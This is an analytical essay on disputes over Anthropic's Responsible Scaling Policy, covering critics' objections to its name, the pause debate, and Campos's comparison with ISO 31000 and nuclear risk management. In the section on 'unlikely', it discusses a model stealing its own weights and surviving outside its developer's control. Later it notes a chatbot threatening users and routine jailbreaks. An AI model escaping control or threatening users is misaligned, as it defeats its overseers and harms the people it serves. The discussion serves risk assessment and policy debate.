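Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 but set no calendar date for doing so. It had to write the definition before training any model past the warning threshold in its ASL-3 tests, and it could amend the policy before then.

Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on 15 October 2024. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the new version set capability thresholds at which safeguards had to become stricter. AGORA's summary describes an ASL-2 standard for current models and an ASL-3 standard for models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop chemical or biological weapons or doing AI research on their own, but no ASL-4 standard. At the start of 2025, more than 15 months after the original promise, the reader who looked back on Hubinger's post still complained that Anthropic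 had not set out its requirements for ASL-4.

This did not yet mean that Anthropic had missed its original deadline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) reached version 2.1 on 31 March and version 2.2 on 14 May, the same month the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it was applying lessons from the past year and that governance of such a fast-moving field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". The changes illustrate Christiano's worry about oversight, because Anthropic was revising the rules shortly before the stricter ones took effect.

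The 2023 deadline for defining ASL-4 is hard to date. Under the first policy, a positive test result was supposed to determine the deadline, but Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without a clear result either way. Even if May 2025 counts as the deadline, the original promise is still ambiguous. A description of ASL-4 capabilities and tests would have satisfied the detailed version, but anyone who took "defining ASL-4" to include the safeguards would have expected much more.

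In July 2025 The Midas Project's *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark* criticised the policy for last-minute changes that weakened it, unclear language that made the company harder to hold to account, and implausibly high risk thresholds for requiring more safeguards. Forum users had a similar dispute over whether "insider" in version 2.2 included people who worked for the companies that ran Anthropic's data centres. One participant concluded that such a detailed policy was probably a bad idea, because it was hard to know in advance which measures would reduce risk most. Wasil, by contrast, had wanted more detail so that a company could not wait until it had to keep its promise to decide what the promise meant.

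*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that in 2026 Habryka considered the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should never have published it. It also quotes him as saying that the company was right to abandon the policy but should answer for breaking its promises. In 2023 he had complained that Anthropic could meet every requirement on its list whenever it chose to commit the resources. That complaint is compatible with his later view if the later requirements were much harder to meet than those for ASL-3. Christiano had expected them to be, predicting that protecting an ASL-4 model from a determined state would be extremely difficult.

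## The objection that "responsible scaling" legitimized continued scaling

Some critics would have objected to RSPs even if Anthropic had filled in every blank. They thought the policies made it respectable to keep building more powerful AI when the right course was to stop. Their objection often ran together three claims:

- The name "responsible scaling policy" assumes that scaling will continue and that companies can do it responsibly.
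- Proponents made a moratorium look extreme by presenting RSPs as a middle ground.
- Prominent people supported RSPs much more loudly than they stated their own belief that development should stop.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can judge what the name assumes by reading it, but showing that it misled people would take evidence about those who heard it. The claim about the middle ground also requires evidence about the audience, since proponents could have called a moratorium extreme without changing anyone's mind. The claim about prominent people is that they hid something, so a critic has to compare what they believed in private with what they said in public.

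### What the name assumes

Habryka discussed the name with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* He thought the name falsely suggested that the speed of scaling matters most to acting responsibly, that responsible scaling is clearly possible, and that an AI company should keep scaling by default. He admitted to being "a bit paranoid" about such terms because he felt people had repeatedly changed what "AI alignment" meant.

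Habryka also quoted James Payor, who had written on Twitter that "AGI Scaling Policy" would be a more honest name. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Payor otherwise liked the content of the policies, but said the assumptions in the name seemed deliberately chosen to make it harder to coordinate a stop. Neither his remark nor the dialogue includes evidence of why ARC Evals chose the name, which would be needed to prove this.

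Greenblatt agreed that the name was probably a mistake. He didn't think it did much harm, though he acknowledged he might be underestimating how much names matter. One alternative in the dialogue was for ARC Evals to ask companies for plain "scaling policies" and then advise them on which ones would be responsible. Outsiders, rather than the company, would then decide whether a policy deserved to be called responsible.

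Habryka objected similarly to ARC Evals' definition, under which an RSP "specifies" the capabilities a developer is prepared to handle safely. He said a document cannot settle what a developer can handle safely, because that depends on the actual model and safeguards. Greenblatt suggested saying that the developer *claims* it can handle those capabilities. He hoped that once companies had put such claims in writing, others could argue that their plans were not safe enough.

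Habryka proposed "conditional pause commitments", in which companies would say when they would stop and when they would resume, and others would criticise their answers. Greenblatt thought this was a better term and concept, but pointed out that it left out safeguards, which often determine whether a pause is necessary. The name would also have made it more obvious when a policy had no real stopping condition, which was Habryka's main complaint about Anthropic's policy.

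Joe Collman, another forum commenter, thought the misleading word was "scaling", not "responsible". In a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, he suggested "responsible training and deployment policy" and compared the existing name to "responsible fishing policy", which implies that people can fish responsibly and will go on fishing. The comparison is good, but it also shows how the name could be defended. A responsible fishing policy may close a fishery until the stock recovers, and ARC Evals wanted RSPs to work roughly that way. Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute was willing to keep "scaling" and suggested "controlled scaling" or "safety-first scaling".

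Christiano conceded in his October post that "responsible scaling policy" might not be the right name. Even if very good RSPs cut the risk tenfold, he wrote, a lot of risk would remain, and people could reasonably complain that private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction were not "responsible". A more pessimistic person, he added, might expect a risk above 10% even if every developer had a very good RSP. He thought the word had one advantage, because a company that calls itself responsible has to defend the claim and becomes vulnerable if it can't. But he thought the name would do harm if it gave people a false sense of security, and he cared more about what the policies contained.

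Other industries use the word for much smaller risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos observed that it is easier to show that a nuclear power plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large-scale catastrophe than to show the same for GPT-5. Christiano's 1% is a thousand times as high, although the two figures describe different harms.

Critics were therefore largely right about the assumption behind the name, and some of their opponents said so. It is less clear that the name misled anyone. Habryka expected most people to take away only that "these people say they are being responsible". The phrase did reach governments. Anthropic's submission to the British government was titled *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and Amodei spoke about the policy at Bletchley, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). But an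 official could hear or even use the phrase without concluding that further scaling was safe. Most other companies later gave their policies different titles, so the name probably had a limited effect.

A new name would also not have removed the policies' underlying assumptions. The commenter who defended the six-month pause in response to *RSPs are pauses done right* worried that RSPs "bake in (and legitimise)" two assumptions. The first is that developers can scale in the near term, before evaluations apply, with only a trivial risk to human survival. The second is that there will be a substantial period when models are capable enough to set off an alarm but not yet capable enough to threaten everyone.

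Habryka had a related worry about both RSPs and his own proposal. If critics agree that a company may continue once it passes certain tests, they may have to accept further scaling by a company that has merely learned to pass them. Greenblatt thought researchers could build an evaluation that gave warning before the risk of catastrophe exceeded 1%, though a 0.1% threshold might be harder. Habryka found this plausible for a typical model, but not for one whose developer had a strong incentive to get past the test. Greenblatt agreed that deciding when a company may move forward was "very tricky".

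### Whether RSPs made a moratorium look extreme

The evidence for this claim starts with what proponents said. In a comment under *RSPs are pauses done right*, Wasil first wrote that ARC Evals had called supporters of a moratorium extreme. When another reader asked where, he admitted that the word was imprecise and revised the comment. He now wrote that ARC Evals implied the moratorium's supporters were unrealistic and put them at one end of a spectrum, opposite people who thought it too soon to worry about catastrophes. That was a fair reading of the original "middle ground" wording, which ARC Evals dropped later that month.

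Amodei did use the word "extreme" in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023). He applied it to both ends of the debate, but called stopping, whether indefinitely or for a specified period, "the most extreme version" of a fear with which he had some sympathy. According to the interview's chapter list, a two-minute chapter on whether to pause AI starts about 34 minutes in. The remark comes fifteen minutes later, a few seconds into the chapter on Anthropic's RSP, so he was using it to introduce the policy.

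Critics soon cited the remark in their case against RSPs. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, the chief executive of Conjecture and a signatory of the March letter, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour said that Amodei had used the RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. This is close to what Amodei said, but it leaves out his sympathy and that he also called the opposite view extreme. But the full remark gives critics another reason to complain. A six-month pause is a stop for a specified period, so Amodei had put the March letter's request in the same category as a permanent ban.

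Leahy and Alfour based their claim that the middle-ground framing did damage on their own conversations with politicians, investors and others. They said people had often told them that they were a minority and that most of the AI safety community did not want all progress towards AGI to stop. They also said that companies racing to build AGI used the framing against them. Both men were campaigning for a stop, and their account is hard to check because it gives no names or numbers.

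In March, Google declined to commit to a pause, and in April, Altman criticised the letter. Both happened months before anyone published an RSP, so RSPs did not cause either response. They could still have influenced officials who were deciding in the autumn what to ask of the companies.

Wasil argued that a moratorium or a licensing system became less likely whenever groups like Anthropic and ARC Evals called such measures unrealistic. He would have been more sympathetic if they had said they would welcome these measures and were offering RSPs in the meantime. He mentioned that some people suspected RSP proponents of diluting the debate on purpose, but he was not convinced.

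Christiano answered that he had mostly advocated voluntary RSPs where the likely alternative was less action, not more, and that he would have had significant reservations if he thought they made regulation harder. He and Wasil could both be right about different audiences. An RSP is an improvement for a company that would otherwise have no policy, but it could be a setback if it leads a minister who was considering something stricter to wait.

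The phrase "pragmatic middle ground" led to a narrower dispute. A defender of ARC Evals wrote that the phrase did not imply that nothing was better than RSPs. A critic replied that it loosely suggested a pause was not a sensible aim. The critic added that ARC Evals had argued that RSPs were practical without comparing their risks with those of other options, and that a practical step is not pragmatic if it predictably leads to more risk. The defender then softened the claim, suggesting that the phrase did not *strongly* imply that RSPs were the best option.

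Amodei's language about campaigners later hardened. According to *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a forum post about an interview he gave in August 2025, he said he was not at all an advocate of pausing the technology and did not think a pause was possible. The post contrasts this with an Anthropic statement from March 2023 that halting AI progress might become necessary. The Decoder later reported that he had called the extreme positions in the debate, including that of the "doomers", "intellectually and morally unserious". These remarks are good evidence of how Anthropic's chief executive saw the campaigners, but they do not show that RSPs turned anyone else against a moratorium.

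### The charge of lying

Leahy and Alfour wrote that they kept meeting people who thought it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but that this was not feasible. These people would therefore advocate something feasible. They thought asking for too much would make others take them less seriously, so they would be careful about what they said, while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour called this lying. Their definition covers anyone who hides their beliefs in a way that predictably leads people to believe something false, whatever the person's intentions. They called RSPs the newest example, because many supporters endorsed RSPs much more vocally than they expressed their private view that all AGI progress should stop.

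They also thought it was bad strategy, because people who keep quiet about an idea that sounds too extreme help make it sound extreme and make it harder for others to speak up. The essay proposed that ARC and Open Philanthropy issue a press release saying that in a sane world all AGI progress would stop, and that if it didn't, there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die. Safety staff at the AI companies would repeat the statement, followed by any company leaders who agreed, and together they would coordinate against those who kept racing.

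Leahy and Alfour wrote that "the loudest silence" came from Christiano, and that others were using his RSPs to make scaling look safe. But a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Christiano had posted his views on RSPs there that same day, which the two could not have known when they wrote the essay. He had drafted the post the week before, after several people asked what he thought. In it he said that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until people were better prepared.

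Christiano replied to the essay that he did not think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would be safer, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. He is the only person the essay singled out for staying silent, and the accusation looks weak against him, at least from the day his post appeared.

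It has more force against Karnofsky, who had promoted RSPs for months when he published his preference for an immediate pause a few days after the essay. He wrote that people had asked him to be explicit about this, and he saw a risk that others would mistake his lack of active campaigning for opposition to things he supported. Until then, someone following the public debate could easily have known that he favoured RSPs but not that he would have preferred a pause. But "lying" seems the wrong word for an omission that he noticed and corrected himself.

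### Second-best policies and honest disagreement

Several readers objected to the essay's suggestion that it is dishonest to campaign for a second-best policy. One gave the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. The reader argued that this is not deceitful unless the person is dishonest about preferring $20. Similarly, someone could think that a perfect society would pause AI but that RSPs made more sense to advocate in this one.

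The example is convincing but answers only part of the essay, because Leahy and Alfour were complaining that people did not mention the $20. If every expert tells a politician that $15 is the right wage and none says they would prefer $20, the politician will probably misjudge what experts think, even if no expert said anything false. For this reason, one commenter who disliked parts of the essay still wanted organisations to state both their ideal policy and what they were currently pushing for.

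Another reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy, or on the companies' safety teams, believed the proposed press release. The reader feared that if they did not, campaigners would treat disagreement as dishonesty. A commenter who was friendly with many of the people the essay criticised said a number of them expected measures short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%. The commenter thought well-implemented RSPs could bring it below 5% if a regulator required them.

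The press release claimed that a sane world would stop and that the risk of catastrophe must exceed 10% otherwise. A person could honestly accept only the first claim. For example, someone might think the risk is 20% with no new rules, 4% with strict RSPs that a regulator enforces, and 1% with a lasting global pause. They could support RSPs without hiding anything.

Some people who favored a stop did not want to campaign for one. One commenter would have pressed a magic button to halt all progress towards AGI for 50 years, but did not think it important to get everyone to say so publicly. This commenter doubted that a generic pause would be good government policy, and argued that climate advocacy had benefited when scientists said the danger was real but suffered when they were pressed to endorse shrinking the economy. Another participant asked whether such people would at least say that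 "ideally, we'd stop all AI progress".

The essay's section on "lying for personal gain" persuaded even fewer readers. A commenter who agreed with much of the essay pointed out that if seeking influence to bring about a good future counts as personal gain, so does almost any practical step towards an unselfish goal. The essay also provided no evidence about motives, which was needed to support the accusation.

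An animal welfare advocate thought that no social movement would have succeeded if it had refused to compromise. Someone else suggested that Leahy and Alfour might be useful because they were uncompromising, through what researchers call the radical flank effect, in which radical demands make moderate ones easier to accept. If this effect was at work in 2023, the campaign for a moratorium may have helped RSPs spread by making them look reasonable, even though many campaigners thought RSPs were inadequate.

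### What officials heard

Readers also looked at Altman's and Amodei's testimony to the US Senate. At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then moved on to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a scientist also testifying, said that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". One reader called this a lie of omission, and noted that Amodei had implied on a podcast that the chance of a catastrophe was 10–25% but had not said so in his own Senate testimony.

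At another hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said, "I don't know", then recommended measures such as standards with outside tests and audits. One commenter thought the answer was misleading because they believed Matheny was more worried than it suggested. Another thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. There isn't enough evidence of what Matheny believed to say who was right.

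All these examples concern how openly people described the danger. Leahy and Alfour wanted them to go further and say that development should stop. By October 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the danger by signing the statement that named extinction as a risk, but people had been much less open about whether they would ideally prefer to stop.

The best support for the essay came from a commenter who rejected its definition of lying. The commenter had spoken to a number of people working on AI policy while evaluating a grant. Many seemed to worry most about AI taking control from humans, but talked to officials about bioweapons because that risk was easier to defend. The commenter did not call this lying, since the policy workers also believed in the bioweapons risk, but was troubled that officials who might still have time to act were not hearing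 their advisers' main concern.

These policy workers also discouraged newcomers from speaking too freely. If an inexperienced group proposes a licensing system, for example, and makes a bad impression on congressional staff, a more established group may find it harder to propose the same thing six months later. The commenter thought this danger was real, but suspected that so much caution was keeping the range of acceptable ideas from widening. At least one policy worker agreed, and wanted different organisations to argue for different things. The commenter admitted to having far less experience of government than the policy workers, who may have been right about how officials would react.

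### What an endorsement was worth

Habryka worried less about lies than about support that people might find hard to withdraw. In the dialogue, he and Greenblatt both put the chance at roughly 60% that Anthropic would set out tests and fairly specific safeguards for ASL-4 within two years, provided no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka was troubled by the other 40%, in which the policy would have led people "to get off of Anthropic's back" and won the support of leaders in AI safety without its most important part ever appearing. The forecast was never cleanly tested, because Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, before the two years were up.

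Habryka also believed that most people working on AI safety already worked for companies trying to build AGI. He feared that if he did not object in 2023, so many careers would soon depend on good relations with these companies that nobody could object effectively later. Greenblatt suggested withholding full endorsement until the ASL-4 standards existed. He also wanted employees to write down in advance the conditions under which they would "loudly quit", so that they did not get used to each small disappointment and stay. This would be an RSP for individuals, with a similar weakness, because the employee who wrote the conditions can also decide that they do not quite apply.

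Both men saw value in written policies. Habryka liked the idea of a contract with the public in which a company promises to do one thing if another happens, and he thought companies should publish their plans for scaling and safety. But he preferred a series of frank interviews in which someone asked Anthropic's leaders why they were building AGI if they thought it had a decent chance of killing everyone. Greenblatt wanted both, because staff can point to a written policy when they object internally or go to the press.

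Habryka pointed out that companies will be reluctant to put their honest expectations about what they will do into a document that binds them. He thought this explained why Anthropic had put off the most important decisions. The same difficulty applies to every later version of Anthropic's policy.

### What the pause organisations asked for

Not all the organisations that wanted a halt in 2023 dismissed RSPs. Aguirre gave the most favourable response, although he commented on *RSPs are pauses done right* as an individual, not for the Future of Life Institute. He said that many of the things the institute had hoped would happen during a pause were already happening, including much work on standards and possible regulation, but that this work was now "racing the un-paused technology". He still wanted the pause, and thought developers might already have reached the point where they clearly did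 not know how to make the next generation of systems safe. He therefore wanted much of what RSP proponents wanted, provided that training stopped while these measures were developed and that outside bodies decided when training resumed.

Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further. Leahy and Alfour named two of them, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the clearest public voices for a stop. Yudkowsky said to "shut it all down", and Soares said "stop", preceded by an expletive.

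PauseAI demanded that developers prove a system safe before training it, which left little room for an RSP that lets them train first and test afterwards. When Meindertsma appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking, the topics included whether less careful developers would continue if careful ones paused, and what to think of researchers who agree that AI is very dangerous but keep improving it. Greg Colbourn, who also wanted an immediate stop, described RSPs as complicated frameworks that might eventually lead to one but in practice let companies carry on with "business as usual".

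ControlAI, a campaign group with views close to Leahy's, was active around the Bletchley summit. A reader who did not fully share the group's scepticism tried to explain it by arguing that Anthropic, having just accepted a promise of $4 billion from Amazon, had a strong reason to conclude that its latest model had not yet reached ASL-3.

A commenter on Christiano's post thought that RSPs would do harm even if companies followed them, by creating a perception of safety without ensuring it, drawing attention away from the damage AI was already doing, and helping the industry write its own rules. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a later forum essay, extends this kind of criticism to the careers of the people involved. It says Amodei and Christiano were among a small group of researchers whose work at OpenAI sped up the development of the GPT models before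 Anthropic existed. This history gives critics a reason to distrust their judgement about when to slow down, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular policy is good.

### The same argument in 2026

In June 2026, Amodei told ABC News that he wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of unsafe AI, though only "in a narrow way" (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*). This counts against the strongest form of the criticism, that Anthropic wanted its policy to replace regulation. But blocking deployment would not stop a company from training a larger model, so it would not satisfy those who had asked for a pause.

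Parts of the pause movement had become more confrontational. ControlAI had largely stopped seeking progress through talks with technical and managerial staff, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was among the campaigners willing to shame the companies publicly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were preparing a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, a far larger demand than the March letter's.

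One critic writing on LessWrong that year made much the same complaint about easy reassurances as Leahy and Alfour had. The critic argued that companies sacrifice very little by issuing essays, voluntary policies and general statements, such as the widely signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and should no longer earn any trust for them. The critic proposed judging companies by actions that require more sacrifice, and gave only a 1% chance that a leading developer would, within a year, consistently support an American bill for a pause conditional on an international agreement.

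Yet this critic also saw some use in safety frameworks. METR's work comparing them could encourage companies to copy the best ones, and a company that had adopted strict rules would have a reason to lobby for laws imposing the same rules on its rivals. Hubinger had hoped in 2023 that voluntary policies would lead to law in a similar way.

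## The first policies compared with established risk management

Campos objected to the content of RSPs as well as their name. Industries such as nuclear power already had a method for deciding whether a risk was acceptable, and he thought ARC Evals had offered a weaker substitute. When he published *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* on 25 October 2023, he had spent four to six months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, in addition to his work on AI standards. By his own account, he had spent only a few dozen hours on RSPs.

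### How risk management usually works

Campos described six steps that most industries follow in some form. For an AI developer, they would look like this:

1. Set the acceptable risk. The developer decides how likely a harm of a given severity may be. One of Campos's examples was a 1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity.
2. Identify the risks. Staff list everything that could go wrong, using systematic methods so that they miss as little as possible.
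3. Assess them. For each risk, they estimate the likelihood and severity and compare the result with the limit.
4. Treat them. The developer changes the project until every risk is within the limit, for instance by cutting off a model's internet access or adding human oversight.
5. Monitor. As the project continues, staff check that their estimates still hold and that they have not missed anything important.
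6. Report. The developer tells the people at risk how much danger they face and what it is doing about it.

Capability evaluations, the core of an RSP, belong mainly to the fifth step in this scheme. Campos thought they were a good way to monitor known risks but could not replace an assessment of how large those risks were.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a general version of this process in *Risk management* (2018), the current edition of its standard ISO 31000. The guidelines are for organisations of any kind. An organisation first defines its criteria for judging risk. It then identifies and analyses its risks, compares them with the criteria, treats them, monitors the results and reports on them.

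ISO 31000 would not have required Anthropic to publish a number, because it lets organisations express likelihood in words. Nobody can certify a company against the standard either. It also defines risk in terms of an organisation's own objectives, so a company that aims to build human-level AI could set a high limit on risk, although it should consider other people's views. Campos himself wrote that most people working on European standards considered ISO 31000 weak, and that risk experts from the medical device industry considered it extremely weak.

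### One figure from nuclear safety

Campos took an example of a firm limit from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. He wrote that the NRC required reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage (severe damage to the fuel) below 1 in 10,000 a year.

The figure is right, but it is not a requirement. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, the commissioners called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" in 1990 and told staff not to impose such objectives as requirements. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) described the NRC's safety goals as "not limits, but something to strive to attain". The main goals concern deaths. For example, the average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death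 from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents.

To get a licence, a plant must follow detailed rules on matters such as design, construction and maintenance. The NRC uses its numerical goals to judge whether those rules are strict enough for reactors in general. This is looser than the arrangement Campos described, but it still has what he found missing from RSPs, because the regulator has publicly stated how much risk it considers acceptable and can check its rules against that.

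The NRC took years to adopt numerical safety goals. Before October 1975, nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of an ordinary American reactor, so regulators relied on cautious assumptions about the worst accidents they could foresee. The NRC's advisory committee recommended numerical goals after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The commissioners began a two-year trial in 1983 and adopted the final policy in 1986. A defender of RSPs could fairly say that AI developers in 2023 were closer to the position of regulators in the 1950s. Campos drew the opposite lesson, that the nuclear industry had become more responsible by repeatedly attempting the estimates, even though experts in the 1970s poorly understood the accidents they were trying to predict.

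### Campos's comparison with ISO 31000

Campos matched the five components of ARC Evals' template to the nearest parts of ISO 31000 and noted what he thought the template lacked.

| ARC Evals' component | Nearest part of ISO 31000 | What Campos thought was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Defining risk criteria | An acceptable likelihood of harm, and so any argument that a model which passes the tests is safe |
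| Protections and evaluation | Risk analysis and risk evaluation | A systematic search for risks and an estimate of their size |
| Response | Risk treatment | A way to tell whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| Accountability | Monitoring, review, recording and reporting | Little, except that Anthropic planned to report its results only after deployment |

The first gap causes the third. Anthropic could list the safeguards for an ASL-3 model, but without a defined acceptable level of risk, nobody could judge whether they were sufficient. Campos, for example, thought the ASL-3 measures left a significant chance that Russia or China would steal a model, and said he knew of no RSP supporter who denied it. Anthropic had not said how likely such a theft was or what harm it might cause.

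The first policies also lacked a search for risks, and a numerical limit would not solve that problem. ARC Evals and Anthropic began with a few dangerous capabilities they had already thought of. Campos pointed out that the engineers at Chernobyl had not believed such an accident was possible, and he worried that RSPs overlooked dangers that arise when several capabilities combine.

He referred readers to a review by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), for better methods. It covers ten techniques from industries including finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Campos mentioned one of them, the Delphi technique, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Koessler and Schuett warned that the ten techniques would "certainly not be sufficient" for catastrophic risks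 from AI, but thought companies should still take the simple step of learning from other industries.

ISO 31000 improves less on the competitor clause, which Campos said killed commitments. The passages he quoted include "taking or increasing the risk in order to pursue an opportunity" among the options for treating a risk. A company that believed the world would be safer if it stayed ahead of its rivals could describe staying ahead as an opportunity, but it would have to reconcile the decision with the limit it had set beforehand.

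### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be. For instance, a company might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than one in 1,000. Two models with identical test scores can pose very different risks if one company guards its model closely and another lets anyone download it. The risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

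Campos illustrated the problem with ARC Evals' sample threshold for bioweapons. A model would cross it by enabling most people with any life sciences degree to do about as well as specialists with PhDs could without it. Campos asked why the line should be a majority and whether it would be fine if the model helped only 10% of them, questions nobody can answer from the capability alone.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a developer could choose a risk threshold, map the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and then find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold.

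Suppose a developer accepts a 0.1% chance each year that its model will make a biological attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. It estimates a 5% yearly chance that someone seriously attempts an attack and seeks the model's help, and a 20% chance that this person gets past its safeguards. The chance that an attacker gets help is then 1% a year (5% × 20%). The developer stays within its limit only if that help turns failure into success in at most 10% of cases (1% × 10% = 0.1%). A capability threshold set at the point where the model could help most novices would therefore be far too high.

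If attempts are a tenth as common, the chance that an attacker gets help falls to 0.1% a year, and the developer would stay within its limit even if the model's help always turned a failed attack into a successful one. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely the harm was, and warned that this could make capability thresholds too restrictive. Campos expected the lack of risk estimates to let dangerous models through. Without an estimate, a company cannot tell whether its thresholds are too strict or too lax.

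### What "unlikely" might mean

Campos objected that Anthropic had left the word "unlikely" undefined in a passage about a model escaping from its developer. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model would be "unlikely" to be able to survive in the real world, and unlikely to get past even simple measures to stop it stealing its own weights. Campos said it made a huge difference whether "unlikely" meant one in ten, one in 100 or one in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below one in 1,000, and he considered the two higher figures alarming.

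This is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a model would have to both beat the security and survive outside to escape for good. If each had a one in ten chance and the two were independent, the chance of both would be one in 100. They are probably not independent, since a model clever enough to beat the security is also more likely to survive outside, so the real figure could be much closer to one in ten. Readers can't tell which from Anthropic's wording.

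As with the risk of theft, small yearly chances add up over time, and they add up faster when several developers run the same risk. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe over three years for one developer and for four developers whose risks are independent.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe per developer | One developer, three years | Four developers, three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
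| 1 in 100 | 3% | 11% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 46% |
| 1 in 10 | 27% | 72% |

The risks would not be fully independent, because developers use similar methods and might all make the same mistake. If they all failed or all succeeded together, the chance of failure for the group would be the same as for one developer. The real figure is probably between the two columns. Even so, a company that calls a 1% yearly risk "unlikely" is accepting a risk that looks much worse when several companies accept it too.

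Campos informally asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. He reported estimates above 1% and as high as 5%, assuming that developers' ability to measure capabilities did not improve. He did not say how many people he asked or how he chose them, and the respondents may not have been picturing the same system, because ASL-3 still had no upper limit.

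He proposed a proper assessment to replace them. An independent body would choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts who represented the range of views and had no conflict of interest. The panel would estimate:

- the yearly chance that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran would steal an ASL-3 system;
- the chance that a stolen system would then leak, or that someone would use it for bioweapons or large-scale cyberattacks;
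- the chance of a catastrophic accident before the ASL-4 tests raised an alarm;
- the yearly chance that someone would misuse the system to cause a catastrophe.

The panel would publish its methods, though it might share the answers about theft with only a few people. Campos said he was working with forecasters and AI experts who could probably carry out the assessment if Anthropic clarified some details. The assessment would have shown whether informed people outside the company found Anthropic's safeguards adequate, and where they disagreed, but it would not have settled the true level of risk.

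### Estimating risks without an accident record

Counting accidents is a poor way to measure the risk of rare catastrophes. A developer with a yearly risk of exactly 1% would still have about a 5% chance of going 300 years without a catastrophe. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1% would therefore take about 300 years of clean operation, or 75 years if the records of four equally risky developers were combined. AI models also change so quickly that a clean record with an old model is weak evidence of how safe the next one will be.

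The same problem affects nuclear power, where confirming a risk of 1 in 10,000 from the record alone would take about 30,000 reactor-years. Engineers therefore break an accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to count, such as a pump not starting, and combine their probabilities. An AI developer can try the same approach, as in the bioweapons example, but it has much poorer data for each step. If each of the three estimates in that example could be three times too high or too low, the final result could be off by a factor of 27. The yearly risk, estimated at 0.1%, could then be anywhere from about 0.004% to 2.7%.

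The risk of deliberate harm is especially difficult to estimate. The commissioners left sabotage out of their 1983 trial safety goals because there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases", according to the NRC history. Terrorist use of an AI model is more like sabotage than equipment failure, since attackers look for weaknesses and change their plans when they meet a safeguard. The nuclear industry is therefore a better guide to estimating the risk of accidents than that of misuse, which was the main concern of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards.

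Campos did not think this difficulty excused developers. In risk management, he argued, "we don't know" counts as a failure, and a company that cannot show that a risk is acceptable has no right to take it. He also thought there was more evidence than people admitted. Users could reliably jailbreak every company's models, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened people after months of testing. He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the Challenger space shuttle disaster and concluded that small faults in earlier flights had been warnings, even though the flights landed safely.

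Small failures show that developers have imperfect control of their models, which supports Campos's argument for caution. They are less useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody knows how often a failure such as a chatbot threatening users would be followed by something much worse.

### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger answered Campos's forum post within hours. He found it "very frustrating" because most of it argued that current RSPs were insufficient, a point Hubinger accepted. In another comment, he had said that Anthropic's conditions and safeguards would not be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe, although he insisted that the company had stated them clearly. He thought the important disagreement was whether putting RSPs into law would make better rules easier or harder to pass later.

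Campos had discussed this only briefly. He expected companies to push for a weak version, and thought officials would struggle to tell it from a strong one because nobody had quantified the details that separated them. He also thought dangerous systems might arrive before governments had time to revise a bad law. Hubinger thought such a short timetable was unlikely. He expected new chances to pass laws to come "in rapid succession" as AI became more important to the economy.

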